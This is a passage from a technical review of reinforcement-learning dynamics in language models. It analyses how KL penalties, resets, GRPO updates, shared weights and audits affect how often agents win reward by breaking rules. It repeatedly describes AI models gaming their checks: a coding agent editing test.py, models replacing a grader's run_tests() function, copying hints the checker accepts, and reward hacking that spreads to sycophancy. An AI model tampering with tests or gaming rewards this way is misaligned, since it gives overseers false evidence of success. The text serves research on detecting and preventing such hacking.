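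In the ideal case, resets weaken the penalty. Each period multiplies the odds of success over failure by e^(1/β), and the next period starts from the result. Ackermann and colleagues show that i periods have the same optimum as a single period with coefficient β/i. For the coding agent at β = 1, two periods would raise the violation rate to 3.2% and five to 4.7%, the values the table gives for 0.5 and 0.2. For R1-Zero, 26 completed periods at 0.001 would correspond to a coefficient of about 0.00004. In experiments, though, a weaker penalty did not fully replace resets. On a summarisation task, resets raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed coefficient matched that. Ackermann and colleagues think long training between resets leads the model to solutions where small changes in its weights matter less.

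The filter baseline holds through any number of ideal resets, since every period preserves the mix of successes it starts with. But suppose side effects of training change that mix, raising the odds that a success violates the constraint by a fifth in each of 26 periods. With a fixed reference, the penalty would pull against the accumulated change, however weakly. With resets, each new reference includes the change so far, so the penalty starts to discourage reversing it. The odds would grow 114-fold, taking violations from 4.8% of successes to about 85%. This rate of drift is invented, but the possibility of such compounding is a reason to compare violation rates with those of the original model as well as the latest reference.

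### Limits on drift without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a policy fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty (β = 0). Each update reweights responses that the current policy already produces, while supervised fine-tuning can train on text the model would almost never write. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently small on-policy step keeps the new policy within a bounded divergence of the previous one. Clipping also limits this divergence, with a bound roughly proportional to the square of the clipping range.

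These limits apply to each step separately, so small changes can accumulate. For the coding agent to go from tampering in 1% of rollouts to 99%, its log-odds of tampering must rise by 9.2. If that rise were spread evenly over 1,000 steps, no step would need to move the policy by more than about 0.00001 nats of KL divergence. Some recipes also set very loose clipping limits. For the first stage of reinforcement learning in R1 itself, DeepSeek set the clip range to 10, so a token with a positive advantage could become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect.

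In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models retained more of their earlier abilities. The total divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. A curve fitted to this relationship explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

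They also tested whether learning from failures was responsible. A method that sampled from the current policy and reinforced only correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. The deciding factor was therefore whether the responses came from the current policy. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the fully accurate distribution closest to the original model.

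Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a policy and discarding every failure produces the fully successful policy with the smallest divergence from the original. For the coding agent, this policy tampers in 4.8% of rollouts. The closest policy that always succeeds without tampering is 0.05 nats further from the original. Staying close to the original model therefore favours keeping some violations over removing them. The paper also proves that policy gradients converge to the closest successful policy, but only under regularity conditions and for an idealised procedure that alternates between reweighting responses and fitting the model to them. Ordinary gradient ascent is biased towards responses that were common at the start, so it doesn't generally reach that policy.

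General abilities can also survive while one rule erodes. Measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π), the direction Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive, a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 10% adds only about 0.07 nats, while raising the pass rate from 20.8% to 99% adds about 3.1 nats. A tenfold increase in tampering would therefore hardly show against the change that training is meant to produce. One of their benchmarks tests instruction-following, but they didn't track any rule that conflicted with success.

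How much the weights change is no better a guide. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. This is partly because the storage format rounds away very small updates. When Shenfeld and colleagues used a more precise format, they no longer found unchanged weights, though performance stayed the same. They also found that measures of weight change predicted forgetting poorly.

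### Closeness to a model that imitates people

Even a strong KL penalty can only keep a policy close to the reference model, which may imperfectly imitate the people whose behaviour the developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model and still do things those people would never do.

They start from the premise that a good imitator has to allow for things it hasn't seen. Suppose the coding agent's reference policy had learned from 10,000 demonstrations in which nobody edited the tests. A cautious predictor still shouldn't give an edit zero probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for events that haven't happened yet, gives about 1 in 10,000. Making the edit certain would then add 9.2 nats of KL divergence. With a million such demonstrations it would add 13.8, so a hundredfold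 increase in data raises the divergence by only half. At β = 0.001, the penalties are 0.009 and 0.014.

The divergences are also in different directions. Training an imitator makes KL(trusted ‖ imitator) small, where "trusted" is the demonstrators' behaviour. Safety would require KL(agent ‖ trusted) to be small, and that doesn't follow even if the agent is also close to the imitator. For example, the demonstrators might never edit the tests, while the imitator does so one time in 10,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrators.

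Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every program that could explain its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then pursues high reward. Both fit all data from before the event equally well, so the imitator must give the second program some weight. An agent can follow that program after the event, and the program's extra length limits the agent's divergence from the imitator, no matter how long the agent acts afterwards. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that hasn't yet happened more complex, and this complexity grows extremely slowly.

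The danger arises only if the reward is flawed enough that nearly maximal reward is harmful, the agent can find a strategy that earns it, and a simple new event occurs. It also depends on the length of the extra program. If the program took 1,000 bits, switching to it would increase the KL divergence by up to about 693 nats. With a maximum reward of 1, the penalty would be up to about 0.69 at β = 0.001, which is a serious deterrent, but only up to about 0.07 at β = 0.0001.

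The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to say little or nothing, because a silent student counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the conversation had a pattern of silence, Mixtral predicted more of it, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common, even though the divergence per token was smaller.

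This experiment supports the claim that a modest divergence can permanently redirect a model into simple, unwanted behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal predictor and the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its high reward. The theorem also proves only that a harmful policy exists within the KL limit. Training has to find that policy from sampled rollouts, and an act with a probability of one in a trillion would probably never appear in a run of eight million rollouts. That difficulty offers little protection in the case of the coding agent, because tampering already appears in 1% of its rollouts.

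Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible model of the demonstrators assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If one of those models is correct and the demonstrators never edit the tests, the imitator gives editing them a probability of zero, and any policy that ever edits them has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator. The researchers had no practical way to build this imitator for a language model, and it would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

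## Competition between compliant and violating successes on the same prompt

At the small coefficients developers usually choose, a KL penalty does little to preserve the mix of compliant and violating successes, so other parts of training can change it. One of these is the ordinary gradient step, which raises the probability of a common success faster than that of a rare one, even when both earn the same reward on the same prompt. This can displace rare violations, but it can also displace honest solutions. Countdown-Code reports a decline in honest solutions that the filter baseline cannot explain.

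### Why the likelier success gains

The filter baseline assumes multiplicative updates, which raise the logits of all successes at the same speed. Under an ordinary gradient, the speed for response i is π_i · A_i, its probability times its advantage. The factor π_i comes from sampling. In groups of 16 rollouts, a response with probability 19.8% appears about three times per group, and one with probability 1% appears about once in six groups. Each appearance raises that response's logit by the same amount. The natural gradient compensates by dividing by the probability.

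Let P be the pass rate on the prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, every success has an advantage of 1 − P. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so for two successes

d/dt ln(π_1/π_2) = (π_1 − π_2)(1 − P)

The more likely success becomes even more likely relative to the other, which widens the gap and strengthens the effect. The process slows only as the pass rate nears 100%, when few failures remain to learn from. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for any two rewards, where the right-hand side is π_1·A_1 − π_2·A_2.

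Suppose the coding agent faces a bug with one obvious fix, and all its compliant successes use that fix. The fix has a probability of 19.8% and the edit to test.py has a probability of 1%, so the log-ratio of the fix to the edit grows by 0.188 × 0.792 ≈ 0.15 per unit of time.

Sinha and colleagues argue that this collapse follows from maximising expected reward, whatever the optimisation algorithm. That seems too strong, because the natural gradient maximises the same expected reward without changing the ratio. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, attribute the collapse to the training dynamics instead.

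### How chance removes a rare success

The equation describes the average update, which would keep two equally likely successes equally likely, but random variation in a finite sample makes one more likely than the other. Lochab and colleagues showed this with a softmax policy over 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each. When the correct outputs began in the ratio 4:2:1, or even 1.5:1.2:1, the one that started as most likely came to dominate in all five runs. When they began equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on the seed. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

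Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, tested whether a correct way of reasoning that becomes rare during training can recover. Their policy chose among 300 responses, and the correct ones formed two clusters representing two ways of reasoning. In 832 of 900 runs, one cluster became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group of rollouts would contain less than one example of it on average. The cluster rose back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs. The runs used KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, ten and fifty times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. Training didn't reach the optimum under this penalty, which keeps the original ratio between the clusters.

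By that measure, the coding agent's tampering is already very rare when training starts, since a group of 16 contains 0.16 violations on average. Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of a rare success as irreversible. This is true for practical purposes in their small policy, although the average update still slightly raises the probability of a rare success.

Plyusov and colleagues find that training is most likely to lose rare successes when groups are of intermediate size. Small groups often have identical rewards and so don't change the policy, while large ones usually include the rare success. For the coding agent, the chance that a group updates the policy without containing a violation is 31% with 2 rollouts, 83% with 16 and 28% with 128. The usual group sizes are therefore close to the worst for keeping a rare success, which is an advantage when that success is a violation.

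### The same narrowing in language models

Language models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct solutions to 800 training problems before and after GRPO. Training tended to raise the probability of solutions that were already likely and seldom raised that of the rarest ones. Under the filter baseline, no correct solution should have become less likely.

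d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of puzzles and programming tasks with several valid solutions, in which the checker also identifies the solution a model used. They measured how often two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on five kinds of task, this figure fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the Python tasks, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO the number was as low as 22. Sampling more didn't help. The researchers gave a smaller model 50% more rollouts, either through longer training or through larger groups, and it still gave almost the same solution every time.

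The test problems were separate from the training problems, so the narrowing must have spread across prompts through shared weights. The one-prompt equation therefore can't fully explain it.

### One violation against a thousand honest solutions

If the dominant solution complies with the rule, collapse preserves compliance. Suppose each response has a weight w proportional to e raised to its logit, scaled so that the weights initially equal the probabilities. The reciprocal 1/w falls at the same speed for every success, so the difference between the reciprocals of any two successes stays constant.

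With a single fix for the bug, the reciprocals start at 1/0.198 ≈ 5 for the fix and 1/0.01 = 100 for the violation. When the fix's reciprocal has fallen almost to zero, the violation's has fallen only to about 95. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, the fix's weight has grown nearly 400-fold and the violation's by about 5%. The violation rate is then about 0.01%, compared with nearly 5% under the filter baseline.

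Compliant solutions may vary much more than violations do. A programmer can often fix a bug in several places and with several algorithms, while tampering may be the same short move each time, such as replacing the body of a test with a line that always passes. Suppose the agent has 1,000 equally likely compliant solutions, each with a probability of 0.0198%, and its violations all follow one pattern with a probability of 1%. The push on the violation's logit is 0.01 × 0.792, and the push on each compliant solution's logit is 0.000198 × 0.792, where 0.792 is the reward for success, 1, minus the average reward, 0.208. The violation's log probability therefore grows about 50 times as fast as that of each compliant solution, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Compliant successes are still about 20 times as common in total, but in a tabular policy, where every solution has its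 own logit, each one rises only according to its own probability.

The next table extends this to a pass rate of 99%, assuming the failures are so varied that training barely changes the weight of any one of them.

| Compliant successes at the start | Violation rate at a 99% pass rate | Compliant successes at a 99% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 solution at 19.8% | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 10 solutions at 1.98% each | 0.03% | 99.0% |
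| 100 solutions at 0.198% each | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 solutions at 0.0198% each | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Filter baseline, any number | 4.8% | 94.2% |

The outcome flips at about 20 compliant solutions, where each is as likely as the violation. Beyond that point, compliant successes fall from 19.8% of rollouts to 0.3%.

All of this is an inference from the equation, since neither Lochab and colleagues nor d'Aliberti and colleagues compared a stereotyped violation with varied honest work. The takeover would also be slow, and a real run might end first. The violation takes about 136 units of time to reach half of all rollouts when it competes with 1,000 solutions, while the single fix takes about 7.

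The weakest assumption is that the 1,000 solutions have nothing in common. Two long rollouts are almost never identical, so for a language model a "solution" has to mean a cluster of similar rollouts, which is how Lochab and colleagues define it. Two repairs that both begin by tracing the failing function share much of their text, so reinforcing one also makes the other more likely. Suppose reinforcing one compliant solution raises each of the others by a fraction s of the amount it raises that one. The compliant solutions then rise as fast as the violation once s reaches about 5%. If they were completely alike (s = 1), they would rise 20 times as fast as the violation.

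Similarity to failures has the opposite effect. Most of the agent's compliant rollouts fail, and a failed repair may look just like a successful one until the last few lines. If compliant successes resembled compliant failures as much as they resembled each other, the downward pushes would slightly outweigh the upward ones, because compliant rollouts have an average advantage of −0.008. An edit to test.py is less similar to a failed repair, so the downward pushes would affect it less.

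Honest solutions may also vary less than they could. ModeBench's Python problems have several hundred acceptable answers on average, but 512 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol produced between one and four different acceptable answers. Those are small exercises, though, and repairs to a large project probably vary more.

Several researchers have proposed ways to stop the collapse, which would also affect the violation rate. Lochab and colleagues add a term to GRPO that favours equal probability for every accepted solution. With 1,000 compliant solutions and one violation, the violation rate would ideally be 0.1%, far better than 98.7%. With one compliant fix and one violation, it would be 50%. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each successful solution and keep training on all of them equally. In the coding agent's case, the store would include an edit to test.py as soon as one had passed,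 and the agent would then be trained on it as often as on any compliant fix.

### An equation for the hacked share

Moya and colleagues derived an equation that takes similarity into account. They divide responses into correct ones, hacks (wrong answers that the checker accepts) and rejected ones. Let p be the acceptance rate and q the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. For each of the three groups, let g be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that group more likely. Under ordinary gradient ascent,

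d/dt ln(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) · [(g_hack − g_correct) · (g_correct − g_rejected) + q · ‖g_hack − g_correct‖²]

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, if correct answers tended to be shorter than rejected ones, and hacks shorter still, a general push towards brevity would help the hacks most. When the term is negative, it suppresses hacking.

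They call the second term *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. As the hacked share rises, it therefore tends to grow faster.

The equation covers many prompts that share weights. With a single prompt and one response of each kind, it reduces to the softmax law above. In the coding agent example, if there is a single compliant fix, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the violating share grows only if it is already above 50%. With 1,000 unrelated fixes, the leakage shrinks to −0.001 and the bias is about q, so the share grows if it is above 0.1%. The agent's actual share is 4.8%, so it would grow in the second case but not in the first.

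Moya and colleagues tested the equation on a small simulated policy whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. At the start, two thirds of its responses were accepted. By their formula, hacks should initially become more common if they made up more than a quarter of accepted responses. With an initial hacked share of 10%, correctness rose throughout training. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell from the beginning.

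They then held the share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Depending on those features, correctness fell early, fell late or kept rising. The outcome therefore depends on the features of the rejected responses as well as the starting share.

### A model that learned to copy the hint

In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt. The checker tested only the last pair of the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint that had the right last pair but was wrong earlier, so copying the hint earned the reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, using a total of only 320 responses.

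| Measure on test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks among accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Each of the three measures moved in the same direction with all five random seeds. A second fine-tuning mixture gave a similar result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%. If the filter baseline had held and every prompt had been alike, correctness would have risen to about 44%. Even if the prompts had differed, correctness should not have fallen on any of them under that baseline.

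This is clear evidence that one kind of success can displace another that earns the same reward. It is weaker evidence about rare violations. Hacks made up more than half of accepted responses from the start, because the researchers had trained the model to produce them, whereas tampering accounts for under 5% of the coding agent's successes. The hack was also nearly as uniform as possible, since the text to copy was in the prompt. The same hack worked on every prompt, so parameter sharing could help it spread.

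### Why the reward record cannot guarantee a repair

A developer who suspects that hacks are crowding out correct answers might look for a correction that uses only what training already records. Moya and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out any guarantee that this would reduce hacks without sacrificing correct answers. The proof swaps the two kinds of accepted response:

1. Take any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or hacked, and call it A. Build labelling B by reversing every label. The checker accepts all of these responses, so both labellings fit its rewards.
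2. Run training twice with the same random choices, once in a world where A is true and once where B is true. The policy starts out the same, samples the same responses and receives the same rewards. The correction depends only on the record, so it is the same too, and the two runs stay identical at every step.
3. If A is true, the correction must lower the responses that A labels as hacks and must not lower the rest. If B is true, it must do the reverse. A single run can't do both.

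Adding randomness to the correction doesn't help, because the random choices contain no information about which labelling is true. Collecting more data from the same checker doesn't help either.

The same argument applies to KL penalties and other methods that use only the policy and the reward. Suppose a hack and a correct answer both earn the reward, and training has already moved the policy towards the correct answer. A penalty that restores the reference model's ratio between the two will then make the hack more common.

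The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, so a method may still work on a particular task. Outside knowledge can also exclude one of the labellings, as a file comparison does for the coding agent. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for rules that a program can't check, such as an instruction to understand the cause of a bug before changing any code.

### What audits add

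An *audit* checks whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the direction in which the probability of hacks rises fastest, and they subtract that direction from the update. This correction alone could also suppress correct answers that resemble the hacks, so they first remove the part of it that would slow the growth of the acceptance rate. Any reduction in hacks is then matched by an equal increase in correct answers. Their guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack the policy produces and the correction to be stronger than the pressure from the reward.

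In the digit task, auditing every accepted response raised correctness from 30.5% to 97.2%, whereas GRPO alone reduced it to 2.2%. Auditing a random quarter of accepted responses still gave 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293. Also protecting the acceptance rate helped mainly early in training. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with this step and 65.6% without it, but the version without it finished slightly higher on the test prompts, at 98.4%.

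Sparse audits worked partly because hacks were so common. At the coding agent's initial violation rate, 320 rollouts would contain about three edits to test.py, and auditing a random quarter of the rollouts would probably catch only one. A file comparison could check every rollout, but rules that need a human reviewer are harder to protect with sparse audits, since most audits would be of compliant rollouts.

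## How training on one prompt changes compliance on others

An audit checks one rollout on one prompt, but the update that follows changes weights the model uses on every prompt. Tampering that earns reward on one task can therefore make tampering more likely on another, and tampering that fails can make it less likely. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how many prompts the tampering works on.

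### A sum over all prompts

Reinforcing a response to one prompt can change the probability of a response to another, depending on how their gradients overlap. Let K be the dot product of ∇ ln π(y | x) and ∇ ln π(y′ | x′), where y is a response to prompt x and y′ is a response to prompt x′. Making y′ more probable on x′ makes y more probable on x if K is positive and less probable if K is negative.

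The effect of training on ln π(y | x) follows in four steps:

1. A small change in the weights changes ln π(y | x) by the dot product of that change with ∇ ln π(y | x).
2. Exact gradient ascent changes the weights in proportion to r(x′, y′) · ∇ ln π(y′ | x′), averaged over all N prompts and the policy's responses to them.
3. Combining these, ln π(y | x) changes at a speed equal to the average of r(x′, y′) · K.
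4. On any one prompt, ∇ ln π(y′ | x′) averages to zero over the policy's responses, so K does too. The average of r · K is then the covariance of r and K.

Hence

d/dt ln π(y | x) = (1/N) · Σ Cov(r(x′, y′), K)

where the sum runs over all prompts x′, including x itself. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived a version for individual tokens, and Li and colleagues applied the formula to wrong answers that a grader accepts. Without shared weights, only the prompt's own term would remain.

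For the coding agent, suppose the gradients of edits to test.py on different prompts overlap with each other by an amount κ and with nothing else. The covariance on each prompt is then κ times the probability of the edit there times the edit's advantage, which is positive where the edit passes and negative where it fails. Training on prompts where the grader accepts the violation therefore makes it more likely on every prompt, and training on prompts where the grader rejects it makes it less likely on every prompt.

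Suppose the grader runs the agent's version of test.py on a fraction u of prompts and restores the original file on the rest, and the agent tampers in 1% of rollouts on both. Where tampering works, the pass rate is 20.8% and the push is 0.01 × 0.792 × κ, or about 0.0079κ. Where it fails, the pass rate is 19.8% and the push is about −0.0020κ. Averaged over all prompts, the push is

κ · v(1 − v)(u − s_C)

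This is the covariance law with u, the average success rate of tampering across all prompts, in place of the success rate on a single prompt. Tampering spreads if it works on more than 20% of prompts. If it works on fewer, training on other prompts pushes the rate of tampering down, even on prompts where tampering always earns the reward.

To keep spreading, tampering has to succeed more often than compliant attempts do, so the success rate it needs rises as the agent improves. Once compliant attempts succeed 65% of the time, tampering has to work on more than 65% of prompts. A violation that works on half the prompts could become more common early in training and less common later.

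An agent may also tamper more often on prompts where tampering works. Suppose tampering works on 10% of prompts, and the agent tampers in 5% of rollouts on those prompts and 0.5% of rollouts on the rest. The overall violation rate is still about 1%, but 53% of all tampering succeeds, so tampering spreads. Li and colleagues therefore use a weighted version of u, in which each prompt counts in proportion to the probability of the violation on that prompt and to the gradient overlap.

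### A wrong answer on 64 multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested the effect of u with a two-layer transformer of about 100,000 parameters and the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The model could give only 100 answers, so the researchers could compute the exact probability of each one at every step. For every problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for each problem in one condition and the same for all 64 in another. The grader made the same number of errors in both conditions.

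The *hack fraction* is the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over the problems. It began at 0.128 because the researchers had put some of the rewarded wrong answers into the model's earlier training data. Under the filter baseline, it would stay there. After 400 steps, it had fallen to 0.025 when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem, but risen to 0.160 when the same wrong answer was rewarded on all of them. True accuracy rose from 44.1% to 97.4% in the first case and to 84.0% in the second.

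The rise to 0.160 is weak evidence on its own because the ten runs behind that average ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the starting value. GRPO with sampled groups of eight gave a much clearer result. The hack fraction fell by 0.103 when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and rose by 0.663 when the same wrong answer worked on all problems.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also mattered a great deal. The table gives the change in the hack fraction:

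| Method | Learning rate | Each wrong answer works on one problem | One wrong answer works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact gradients | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact gradients | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact gradients | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| Sampled GRPO | Chosen by reward | −0.103 | +0.663 |

At every learning rate in the table, hacking ended higher when the wrong answer worked everywhere. Whether hacking rose or fell during training depended on the learning rate. When the wrong answer worked everywhere, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 both brought the reward to about 1.000, so a developer looking only at the reward would have had no reason to prefer the safer rate.

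To check that shared weights caused the difference, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, starting from the same checkpoint. The effect of u almost disappeared. Each doubling of the number of problems that shared a wrong answer raised the hack fraction by 0.002 with separate copies, compared with 0.021 with shared weights. With the universal wrong answer, the separate copies finished 0.090 below the starting hack fraction and reached 95.9% accuracy. (They still departed from the filter baseline, as the single-prompt dynamics of ordinary gradients would lead one to expect.)

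A KL penalty made hacking more common in the condition where each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem. Ordinary training nearly eliminated hacking there, but raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 brought the hack fraction back to its starting value and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference model's mix of answers, which included wrong answers that training would otherwise have removed. A coefficient this large also holds down the pass rate, which probably explains part of the lost accuracy.

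In a further experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a grader that accepted one wrong answer on every problem and another specific to each problem. One repair removed the universal answer and the other removed all the specific ones, each eliminating 64 errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. The grader's reward stayed above 97% throughout, so neither repair would have looked like a failure during training. For the coding agent, this suggests closing a loophole that works on every task before fixing many isolated gaps in the tests.

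It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The model's answers were two digits long, so problems that shared an error shared exactly the same string. A coding agent's edits to test.py would differ in wording from task to task, so their gradients might overlap less. The researchers also supplied the wrong answers, so the model did not have to discover them. Even in this small model, the simple break-even rule was only a rough guide, because it accounts for the same wrong answer appearing on several problems but leaves out other cross-prompt effects that were about as large.

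### Signs of overlap in language models

Nobody has measured the weighted version of u for a violation in a language model, but several studies provide evidence on whether gradients from different prompts overlap. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming, then compared the resulting weight changes. The average cosine similarity was about 0.00001, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Supervised fine-tuning gave values of 0.1 or more.

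In the same study, training on mathematics alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, although the figures above suggest that reinforcement learning on one subject hardly affects another. The two findings are compatible because an update's effect on science answers depends on its overlap with the gradients of those answers, not with the weight change that science training would have produced. A coding agent's prompts also have much more in common with each other than mathematics has with science.

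Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between a model's internal representations of different prompts and responses. It averaged 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B. When such similarities are never negative, one part of the update from a rewarded response raises each of that response's tokens more than any other token in every other context. Rewarding a rollout that mentions test.py could therefore make the file name slightly more likely on unrelated tasks. The rest of the update can counteract this, so the agent would not necessarily edit the file more.

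*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found few cases, either within a prompt or across the training data, where gradients from correct and incorrect rollouts point in opposing directions. However, it sorted rollouts by correctness, and compliant and violating rollouts might differ more.

The weight that training gives each prompt also matters. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses objectives that reward a model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts, which gives hard prompts more weight. If learning from those prompts reduces success on others, the model's average success in a single attempt can fall. GRPO also favours hard prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so training on them could similarly increase violations on other prompts.

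*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides more direct evidence by tracking hacking itself. A model learned to exploit flawed rewards in one domain and was then tested in others. Learning to game programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Learning sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Increases this large are hard to explain if training on one task doesn't affect behavior on very different ones.

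Ariaw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, found a subtler form of spread in the LeetCode environment where a model can replace the grader's run_tests() function. They removed from training every hack, meaning a response that passed only because of its own run_tests(), but kept correct solutions that also wrote the function. Those solutions became more common, and hacks then rose to 0.9% of responses, although none had contributed to an update. Penalising the hacks kept the rate near zero. Removing rewarded violations from the training data may therefore not be enough if similar behaviour still earns a reward.

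### Weak tests that did not breed more errors

If errors that weak tests accept always spread through shared weights, models trained with those tests should get steadily worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with naturally occurring errors in a widely used set of programming tasks. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and thresholds in advance, which prevented picking whichever analysis looked best afterwards.

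The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks, using GRPO without a KL penalty. In one version, a program earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps. A *false positive* was a program that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones.

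In the runs with weak tests, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. On tasks outside the training set, the model trained with strong tests did only 0.20 percentage points better than the one trained with weak tests. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the limit for a negligible effect. Training with weak tests produced 8.37 points more reward, but almost none of that reflected a difference in ability.

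In about 12% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all of the positive advantage. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and judged 47.6% to be truly wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs.

Most of the evidence suggests the errors were there before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and the share of passing programs that were false positives predicted where false positives would appear during training (rank correlation 0.80). When only false positives were counted, untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as trained ones for 9 of 11 persistent errors examined across three model families. On the task with the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests the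 model had not settled on one program that exploited the tests.

Two other small models gave similar results. The false positive rate stayed flat in Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly in deepseek-coder-1.3b. Runs of 800 steps also showed no increase, although there were too few Llama runs to rule out a rise of about four points. These experiments covered only small models on short tasks. They are also only indirect evidence about constraints, because the wrong programs looked like honest attempts and broke no explicit rule.

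### A loophole on every task or a gap in one

Khalifa and colleagues saw a small number of hacks take over in Countdown-Code, while Zhang saw errors persist without growing. Li and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the exploits work on different numbers of tasks. Editing the test file works on every task in Countdown-Code, so each successful edit reinforces the same behavior. A weak test accepts a particular wrong program on a single task, so rewarding that program does little to encourage errors on other tasks. Li and colleagues have not tested this hypothesis, and no estimate of u exists for either experiment.

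The match is only partial, because wrong answers that were accepted on one problem became much rarer in the multiplication experiment, whereas Zhang's false positives stayed about as common. One possible reason is that training on other prompts can make an error rarer only if the model also makes it on those prompts. The multiplication model gave each wrong answer about 0.5% of the time on problems where it wasn't accepted. But a model almost never answers a task about dates with a faulty program for sorting a list, so training on other prompts may have done little to reduce Zhang's false positives.

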